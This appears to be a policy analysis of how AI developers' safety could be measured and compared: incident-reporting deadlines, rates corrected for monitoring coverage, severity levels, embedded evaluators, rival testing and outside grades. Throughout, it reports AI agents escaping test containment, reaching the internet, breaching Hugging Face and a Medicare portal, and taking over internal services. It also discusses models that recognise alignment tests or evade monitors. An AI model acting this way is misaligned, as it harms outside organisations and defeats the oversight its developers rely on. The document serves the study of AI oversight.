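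The European code has a category that fits the breach better. However, the EU's AI Act mainly governs models that companies put on the European market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the research model. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the reporting rules may therefore not cover that model, which carried out most of the breach.

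Most of the deadlines also run from the time a company learns of an event. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July and disclosed it a day later, well within any of these limits. A company that monitors its agents poorly may learn of an event months after it happens and still report on time. This is less of a problem with reactors because operators can hardly fail to notice a scram.

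Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes OpenAI's three tracks for reporting incidents. Straightforward cases should appear within six business days and those needing a little investigation within 12, while complex cases have no fixed timetable. According to NDTV, OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have counted as complex. The most serious events therefore have the loosest deadline, whereas nuclear operators must report emergencies fastest. OpenAI has a fair reason to delay publication, since a hasty report could expose a victim's unrepaired weakness, but it could still notify the victim and a regulator at once.

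Australia may end up with the broadest reporting rule. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that a government review of the Medicare breach recommended that both misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents be reported within a set time. The government accepted the recommendation but has not published a draft law.

As written, none of these rules would produce a peer comparison. California, for example, will publish only anonymised summaries. None of the rules requires companies to report how many hours their agents ran, which would be needed to calculate an incident rate.

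### Correcting for what a company monitors

Suppose firm A records 40 events in 2 million agent-hours, the total time its agents spent working, and firm B records 10 events in 1 million. Their raw rates are 20 and 10 per million agent-hours, so B looks twice as safe. But A monitors 90 percent of its agents' hours and B only 10 percent. If the monitored hours are typical of the rest:

corrected rate = recorded events ÷ (agent-hours × share monitored)

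This gives about 22 per million for A (40 ÷ 1.8 million) and 100 per million for B (10 ÷ 0.1 million). The ranking flips, and B now looks more than four times as dangerous as A.

Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. If events occur independently, the 95 percent confidence intervals are about 16 to 30 per million for A and 48 to 184 for B. A bigger worry is that B may have chosen to monitor its riskiest work. Its overall rate would match A's if events were about seven times rarer in its unmonitored hours than in its monitored ones. This could be the case if B monitors only agents with internet access and its other agents cannot reach anything outside.

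The bias can also make a rate too low. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, but it was not running them in the tests. If B likewise leaves its most dangerous tests unmonitored, its true rate is above 100.

If B raised its coverage to 90 percent and its agents behaved exactly as before, it would record about 90 events instead of 10. Peers who looked only at the raw rate would conclude that B had become much less safe. A body that asked for counts without coverage would therefore give its members a reason to keep coverage low.

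### Severity, exposure and outside checks

A rate that gives a blocked attempt the same weight as the Hugging Face breach would mostly measure blocked attempts. Members would need severity levels, as grid companies have for their events. OpenAI has said it is developing triggers based on severity, but for its own internal responses. A shared scale might look like this:

| Level | What happened | Example from 2026 |
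|---|---|---|
| 1 | A barrier stopped the attempt | An agent in training tries and fails to reach the internet, 8 May |
| 2 | The agent broke a rule, with effects only inside the company | Agents take over an internal OpenAI service |
| 3 | The agent acted on an outside system without permission | Posts on the German wiki |
| 4 | The agent obtained private data or control of an outside system | Hugging Face; the Medicare portal |
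| 5 | People came to physical harm, or an essential service failed | None of the cases above |

Peers could then compare rates of incidents at level 3 and above, which would be harder for a company to hide because they involve an outsider. These incidents are rarer, so chance would affect the comparison more, as it does with scrams.

The agent-hour is also a poor unit of exposure compared with the reactor's critical hour. If a new model does six tasks in the time its predecessor took for one, and is equally likely to break a rule on each task, its rate per hour is six times as high. Counting incidents per task avoids this, but tasks vary from looking up a figure to weeks of programming. Counting incidents per action, such as a command run or a web page opened, may be the best compromise because software can count actions. Whatever the unit, members would have to report tests designed to provoke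 misbehaviour separately from ordinary work, because otherwise the company that tested hardest would have the worst rate.

Outsiders would have to check both the counts and the coverage. They could plant known violations in a company's logs and see how many its monitor catches. They could also search the same logs independently. Suppose a company's monitor finds 40 events and an auditor finds 30, of which 24 are also on the company's list. The monitor caught 24 of the auditor's 30, or 80 percent, so the true number is about 40 ÷ 0.8, or 50. This assumes that an event missed by one search is no more likely to be missed by the other. If well-hidden events tend to escape both, the true number is higher.

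Outside investigators have had some of the access this would require. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI for their study of the Hugging Face breach, which is enough time to study one episode but not to audit a year of logs. They kept to the period OpenAI had defined as the incident, 7 to 13 July. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four evaluators for longer work. ITPro reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will see flagged behaviour and records of interventions, which are close to what an auditor of incident counts would need. But OpenAI selected the evaluators, and their agreements cover only OpenAI.

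### Protection for companies that report

OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control now appears in a lawsuit against it. Other developers' lawyers may therefore advise them to count incidents less carefully or define them narrowly. A voluntary indicator would then work poorly, because the most candid company would supply the most evidence against itself.

The review in Australia recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. A parliamentary committee there also wants to restrict how far regulators can use a voluntary disclosure against the company that made it. The government accepted the review's recommendations, but its announcement did not mention such protection. INPO deals with the same problem by keeping its evaluation reports confidential.

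Protection for companies that report incidents must not amount to immunity. California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If that is true, OpenAI should not escape liability by filing a report. A workable rule would protect what a company reports on time, let regulators use evidence they find on their own, and treat deliberate omissions as a separate offence. Employees would also need protection. Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can flag a case, but the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it.

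### Do small events warn of a first catastrophe?

Even a well-audited incident count might be a poor measure of the risk of catastrophe. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had good indicators while acid was eating through its reactor vessel head. An AI catastrophe might likewise come without smaller incidents beforehand, if a model behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious damage or a person uses an obedient model as a weapon. If a model were skilled at evading monitors, fewer of its incidents would be counted.

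The number of past events does not help much either. If developers have recorded 20,000 small events and no catastrophe, the chance that one such event becomes a catastrophe is below about 3 in 20,000, with 95 percent confidence, by the statistical rule of three. At that upper limit, the next 20,000 events would still bring three catastrophes on average. The calculation also assumes that future models resemble past ones, which is unlikely when developers replace them every few months.

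The Hugging Face breach is the best evidence on the other side. The agents that broke in on 11 July had used methods that OpenAI's staff could have seen developing for weeks, including the message board and the route to the internet through the same internal service. The small events and the large one had common causes, and a reviewer who saw the count of escapes rise in May and June would have had good reason to stop the tests. This is one case, picked with hindsight, and the breach was far from a catastrophe. Thousands of other small events led to nothing comparable. Still, the case supports using the count to find weak containment, a more modest purpose than predicting disaster.

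For that purpose, a company's response time may be more informative than its number of events. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 26 May, but the company did not shut down the hacking tests for good until 19 July, 54 days later. On 20 September it ended the run in under three hours, even though the automatic stop failed. Peers could compare response times even if each company had only a few serious events a year. A fast response would also limit the damage from some kinds of catastrophe, as well as from small escapes, but it would not help if nobody detected a model's escape.

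## Rating AI developers without agreed outcome measures

None of the published plans for an AI industry body includes a grade for a whole company, but outsiders and rivals already assess developers without agreed outcome measures. They check whether a company follows its own safety policy, work inside its offices, test its models or give it a letter grade.

### Two plans for a standards body

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a standards body like FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. The federal government would oversee it, and the industry would probably provide most of its funding. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

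The body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold on them. A model above the threshold would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would at first submit it voluntarily for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for skill at cyberattacks and biological threats, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. The body would update the tests, perhaps quarterly, and replace any that had become too easy. Developers would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model on them. Once the procedure had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the US.

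The benchmark threshold in this plan only determines which models the body tests. Hassabis does not propose a pass mark for safety, and to set one the body would have to decide how much danger is too much. He wants frontier developers to publish technical details, vet key staff and pay for safety research, but the body would only encourage them to do so. It would therefore write standards and eventually enforce a rule about models, but it would not grade the companies. He also suggests that it could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

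OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with other leading AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that this name is tentative and that the companies first wanted federal oversight but dropped the idea after too few officials in the Trump administration backed a draft executive order.

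The Standards Authority does not appear to have launched by the end of November 2026. According to the reports that Stan summarises, it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies have not said how it would enforce these standards. A developer expelled from the Standards Authority could keep selling its models, whereas expulsion from FINRA can end a brokerage's business because federal law requires nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public to belong.

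### Checking a company against its own policy

In a compliance review, an outsider lists the commitments in a company's published safety policy and checks each against the company's records. If the company has promised new tests every six months, the reviewer asks for the dates of those tests. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in mid-2025 committed the company to commissioning such a review of its main procedures about once a year.

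Anthropic's own account of its first year under the policy, published in October 2024, describes two lapses of the kind a reviewer might find. The company completed one set of evaluations three days late, which hardly mattered and which anyone could have caught by checking the dates. It also omitted from its tests some standard techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. This could have made a model look less dangerous than it was, but only a reviewer who knew the techniques would have noticed that they were missing.

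Compliance is also a poor basis for comparing companies that have made different promises. A company that keeps all three of its easy promises scores 100 percent, while one that keeps 18 of its 20 demanding promises scores 90 percent. Ranking by compliance would reward the company that promised less, and a company could raise its score by weakening its policy. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme avoided this problem by using common codes, but its members still cut their toxic emissions no faster than other firms. A common policy for AI developers would therefore need commitments that reduce risk, as well as ones that a reviewer can check.

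### Grading the audit

Two reviewers can reach the same favourable verdict on a company even if one read its documents for a week and the other had access to its systems for months. To show this difference in evidence, *Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. They range from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous verification meant to remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. At higher levels, the auditor sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's word.

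The levels rate the audit rather than the company, so a thorough audit could still find that a developer is careless. They would help a customer decide how much to trust a favourable report. Developers could also agree to undergo audits at a certain level while still disagreeing about how to measure alignment. The auditor would still need a standard for judging whether a company's safety is good or bad. Auditors cannot yet offer the top level, which is a goal for the future.

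### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce test AI models for dangerous or deceptive behaviour, and Goodfire specialises in interpreting models' internal activity.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether their reasoning would give them away | Six people for four months; OpenAI can withhold information for security and other reasons |
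| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; how well its monitors work | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests pick up deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the model | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

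In the pilot described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove confidential material from the public report, which may therefore be incomplete. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's management, will get the complete findings.

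Apollo Research has better terms with OpenAI than METR had in June, when the company's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo says OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the limits on its work as an essential part of the agreement.

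Even so, the pilots fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the messaging system in which staff discuss their work. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

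The events before the Hugging Face breach suggest that she is right. In May, weeks before the break-in, an OpenAI team noticed that agents had reached the internet. An evaluator who talked to that team could have asked why the tests were continuing. Under the current terms, Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

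Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation is not independent if the company has the final say over much of what the investigators see. The magazine's parent organisation has an interest because it has sued OpenAI, but the article's account of the limits largely matches the evaluators' own. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI chose credible evaluators and nobody forced it to act, but agrees that the programme does not fulfil Altman's pledge. According to ITPro, OpenAI presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.

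Goodfire is the least independent. Its findings go mainly to the researchers whose models it examines, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to evaluate a company that might buy it.

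Evaluators also need time to read what they are given, so more access alone would not solve every problem. The three researchers who studied the Hugging Face breach acknowledged they had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones.

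The four pilots have produced no findings yet, but an earlier outside assessment shows that evaluators can put pressure on a developer without grading it. In November 2026 METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up model development at Anthropic. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and that some people called for new regulation in response.

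Using such reports to rank the companies would be a mistake. METR has employee-like access at Anthropic and a narrower assignment at OpenAI, so it might find more faults at Anthropic only because it can see more there. Incident rates are biased in the same way when one company monitors more of its agents' work than another.

### Rivals testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and each gave the other access to versions with fewer restrictions than the public ones, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models*. Rivals have the skills for this work and little reason to overlook a fault in a competitor's product. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, proposed in September 2026 that developers test each other's models.

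In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy during the 2025 exchange, Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more but also made more errors. Which company did better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose that out of 100 questions, model A answers 30, with 3 errors, and model B answers 90, with 25 errors. If a correct answer adds one point and an error subtracts one, A scores 24 and B scores 40. If an error subtracts three points, A scores 18 and B scores −10. The company that writes the test also chooses the penalty, and it may in good faith prefer one that suits how it trains its own models.

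Tests by several rivals would reduce this bias. With nine developers, each could receive eight assessments, and a coordinator could discard the highest and lowest. But every developer would have to give eight competitors access, and each round would require 72 assessments, compared with nine for a neutral tester. With only the three developers now planning the Standards Authority, each would receive two assessments, too few to discard any.

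Companies that test each other know they will be tested in turn, so they may go easy on each other or retaliate after a harsh report. Commercial disputes can also interfere with testing. In August 2025 Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. Giving rivals access before a launch would be even more sensitive, because they could learn what a product can do while they still had time to respond.

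### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a US think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, grades whole companies. Its AI Safety Index is an outsider's rating, not a peer rating, but it gives some idea of how developers respond to grades based on judgement. *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a story by the news agency AFP published on NDTV, describes the July 2026 edition, which was still the latest on the institute's website at the start of December.

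Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine developers in six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got an A in any category, and all nine failed on existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. The graders may be right, but a category that every company fails can't be used to tell the better companies from the worse. Peers had the opposite problem with the NRC's scram threshold, because nearly every plant passed.

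The Future of Life Institute bases its grades on public information and what companies tell it, which limits how much the grades can show. In its answers to the institute's 2025 survey, OpenAI wrote that it had commissioned outside testing before release and had given early versions of its o3 model to government institutes in the US and Britain and to three private testers (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Commissioning outside tests is a useful practice to measure, but a company can do it and still handle the results badly.

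Four of the nine companies, Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek, did not answer the survey for the 2026 edition. Mistral, a French developer that the institute graded for the first time, came last. It told AFP that the institute's framework did not suit its approach to model development. Mistral develops open models, which users can download and modify, so it has much less control over how people use them than a company that runs its models on its own servers. A framework that rewards such control will favour closed developers. That might be justified, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Mistral's objection therefore concerns the framework's validity, which the grade alone cannot establish.

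Small differences in the grades may also depend on who sat on the panel. Suppose graders' scores for a company have a standard deviation of 0.6 points on the usual American scale, on which a C+ is 2.3 and a C is 2.0. The average of seven independent graders then has a standard error of 0.6 ÷ √7, or about 0.23. If two companies' true grades were 0.3 apart and the graders' errors were independent, a panel would rank them in the wrong order about one time in six. The risk is lower if the same graders mark both companies, because a harsh grader lowers both scores. The institute's panel could more reliably separate companies whose grades are several steps apart.

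In the July edition, Meta rose two places to fourth and xAI fell three places to seventh. These changes do not show that earlier grades influenced either company. The evidence would be better if companies fixed the faults that graders had criticised before they fixed comparable faults that graders had not mentioned.

### Why judgement might be enough

A peer body can put pressure on its weakest member without ranking the others precisely. INPO's reviewers identified Peach Bottom as a bad plant by watching people work and comparing what they saw with written objectives. A peer reviewer at OpenAI in late June 2026 could have objected when staff let hacking tests continue after an alert, even without a measure of alignment. Engineers from a rival developer could have recognised poor containment because they run similar tests.

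Judgement can also cover things that nobody has thought to count. A visiting team might notice that safety staff learn about a launch too late to object, or that engineers treat alerts as a nuisance. Two companies with identical checklist results could differ greatly in these respects. If separate teams independently reached similar conclusions about the same developer, the members would have good reason to take them seriously, even though no formula produced them.

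A body can also discipline members for breaking rules, which requires proof of a breach but no overall score. Suppose developers had agreed to notify any outside organisation within three days of learning that an agent had entered its systems. A reviewer could show that OpenAI's delay over the Medicare portal broke this rule using only the dates on which OpenAI learned of its agent's entry and notified the agency that runs the portal. Members could also require each other to submit models for testing 30 days before release, or to keep automatic monitoring on during hacking tests.

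Such rules weaken the argument that peers cannot discipline a firm unless they can tell good safety performance from bad. A member that complied with every rule might still be the most dangerous company in the group, but its peers would have changed its conduct. Whether this reduced the danger would depend on the rules. A ban on hacking tests with a route to the internet is obviously connected to preventing escapes, while a requirement that every company publish a safety policy is much less so.

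### Why companies might ignore the grades

A developer that receives a bad grade can reject the standard used, as Mistral did, and the graders cannot settle the dispute by pointing to a record of accidents. A company could also accept everything its reviewers observed and still argue that its approach is different rather than bad.

The reviewers' motives would also be open to question. US nuclear utilities competed little with each other, but if three AI developers grade one another, two of them could gain customers when the third gets a bad grade. They would also have a reason to be lenient, because they will be graded next. Outsiders could not easily tell which motive had affected the grade. Independent reviewers would help, but they are less likely to know from experience how a frontier developer should run its tests, and a developer would still need to protect its secrets from any reviewer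 who might later work for a competitor.

Finally, reviewers who cannot measure results may give too much weight to documents. A developer can have a detailed policy, well-trained staff and prompt reports while its models behave badly in ways that its tests do not detect. Rule enforcement has a similar problem, because rule writers can only cover dangers they have thought of, and few would have thought to prohibit supposedly isolated agents from sharing a message board.

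### Following one low grade

Suppose the Standards Authority launches, adopts INPO's scale from 1 to 5, and gives a developer called Firm C a 4 after a three-week visit. Half of the review team comes from C's two fellow members and half from independent organisations. The team reports three findings:

1. C took 40 days to notify an outside organisation that an agent had entered its systems, although the members had agreed on a limit of three days.
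2. C's staff let tests continue after five of 12 serious alerts and recorded no reason.
3. C's newest model probably recognises the company's alignment tests, so its true rate of misbehaviour is higher than C reports.

C can hardly dispute the late notification. It may argue that the five alerts were false alarms, but the team can check this by examining each one. C can contest the claim about the alignment tests much more easily, because nobody knows the model's true rate of misbehaviour. C can also fix the first two problems cheaply, by rewriting its procedures and training its staff, while fixing the third might delay a launch by months. C's managers would therefore have good reason to correct the first two problems, announce that they had acted on the review, and reject the third finding.

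Whether C delays the launch depends partly on who sees the grade. Suppose a delay would cost C $400 million, and its customers spend $6 billion a year with it. If the grade is public and 5 percent of that business leaves for a year, C loses $300 million, less than the delay would cost. If 10 percent leaves, C loses $600 million, and delaying is cheaper. If the grade is private, C loses no customers over it. Its directors could still insist on a delay. Philadelphia Electric's directors acted after INPO wrote to them, but the NRC had already shut their plant, whereas C's models would still be on sale.

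C's rivals could confront its chief executive at a private meeting, lend C engineers or show how they handle alerts themselves. They would be more persuasive if they had delayed one of their own launches for similar reasons, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. C's chief executive could reply that a delay would benefit its rivals. The rivals could expel C, but C could keep selling its models and might tell the public that competitors had tried to hold it back. If they jointly pressed suppliers or customers to avoid C, they could face antitrust claims. A rival might also mention C's grade to C's customers. An AI body that kept grades private would need to forbid this, as INPO does.

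Customers would probably care most about the first two findings. A bank that lets C's agents work on its systems would want to know at once if one of them accessed something it should not. It could put a notification deadline in its contract and demand access to the agents' logs, even if it had no opinion on the alignment tests. Other customers might care more about price and ability. An insurer could see private grades and charge C more for cover, as the nuclear utilities' mutual insurer can, but AI developers have no comparable insurer they all depend on.

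A regulator could not punish C for receiving a 4, because a low grade is not an offence. If the late notification also broke a legal deadline, the regulator could act on that alone. It could also treat the grade as a reason to demand documents or inspect the company. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that a state can act without any peer rating. Australia's planned regulator could require independent evaluation of C's models as a condition of operating there, and breaking the rules would carry what the government calls "significant penalties". Piper Alderman notes that the government has not said when the law would start or which companies it would cover.

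Such a regulator could settle the dispute over C's alignment tests in a way C's peers could not. It could require C to let a second team build its own tests and run them on the new model before launch. This team would include no one from the first team and no employees of C's rivals. If it also found much more misbehaviour than C had reported, C could no longer blame its competitors for the result. If it found no more than C had, the Standards Authority would have reason to reconsider the grade.
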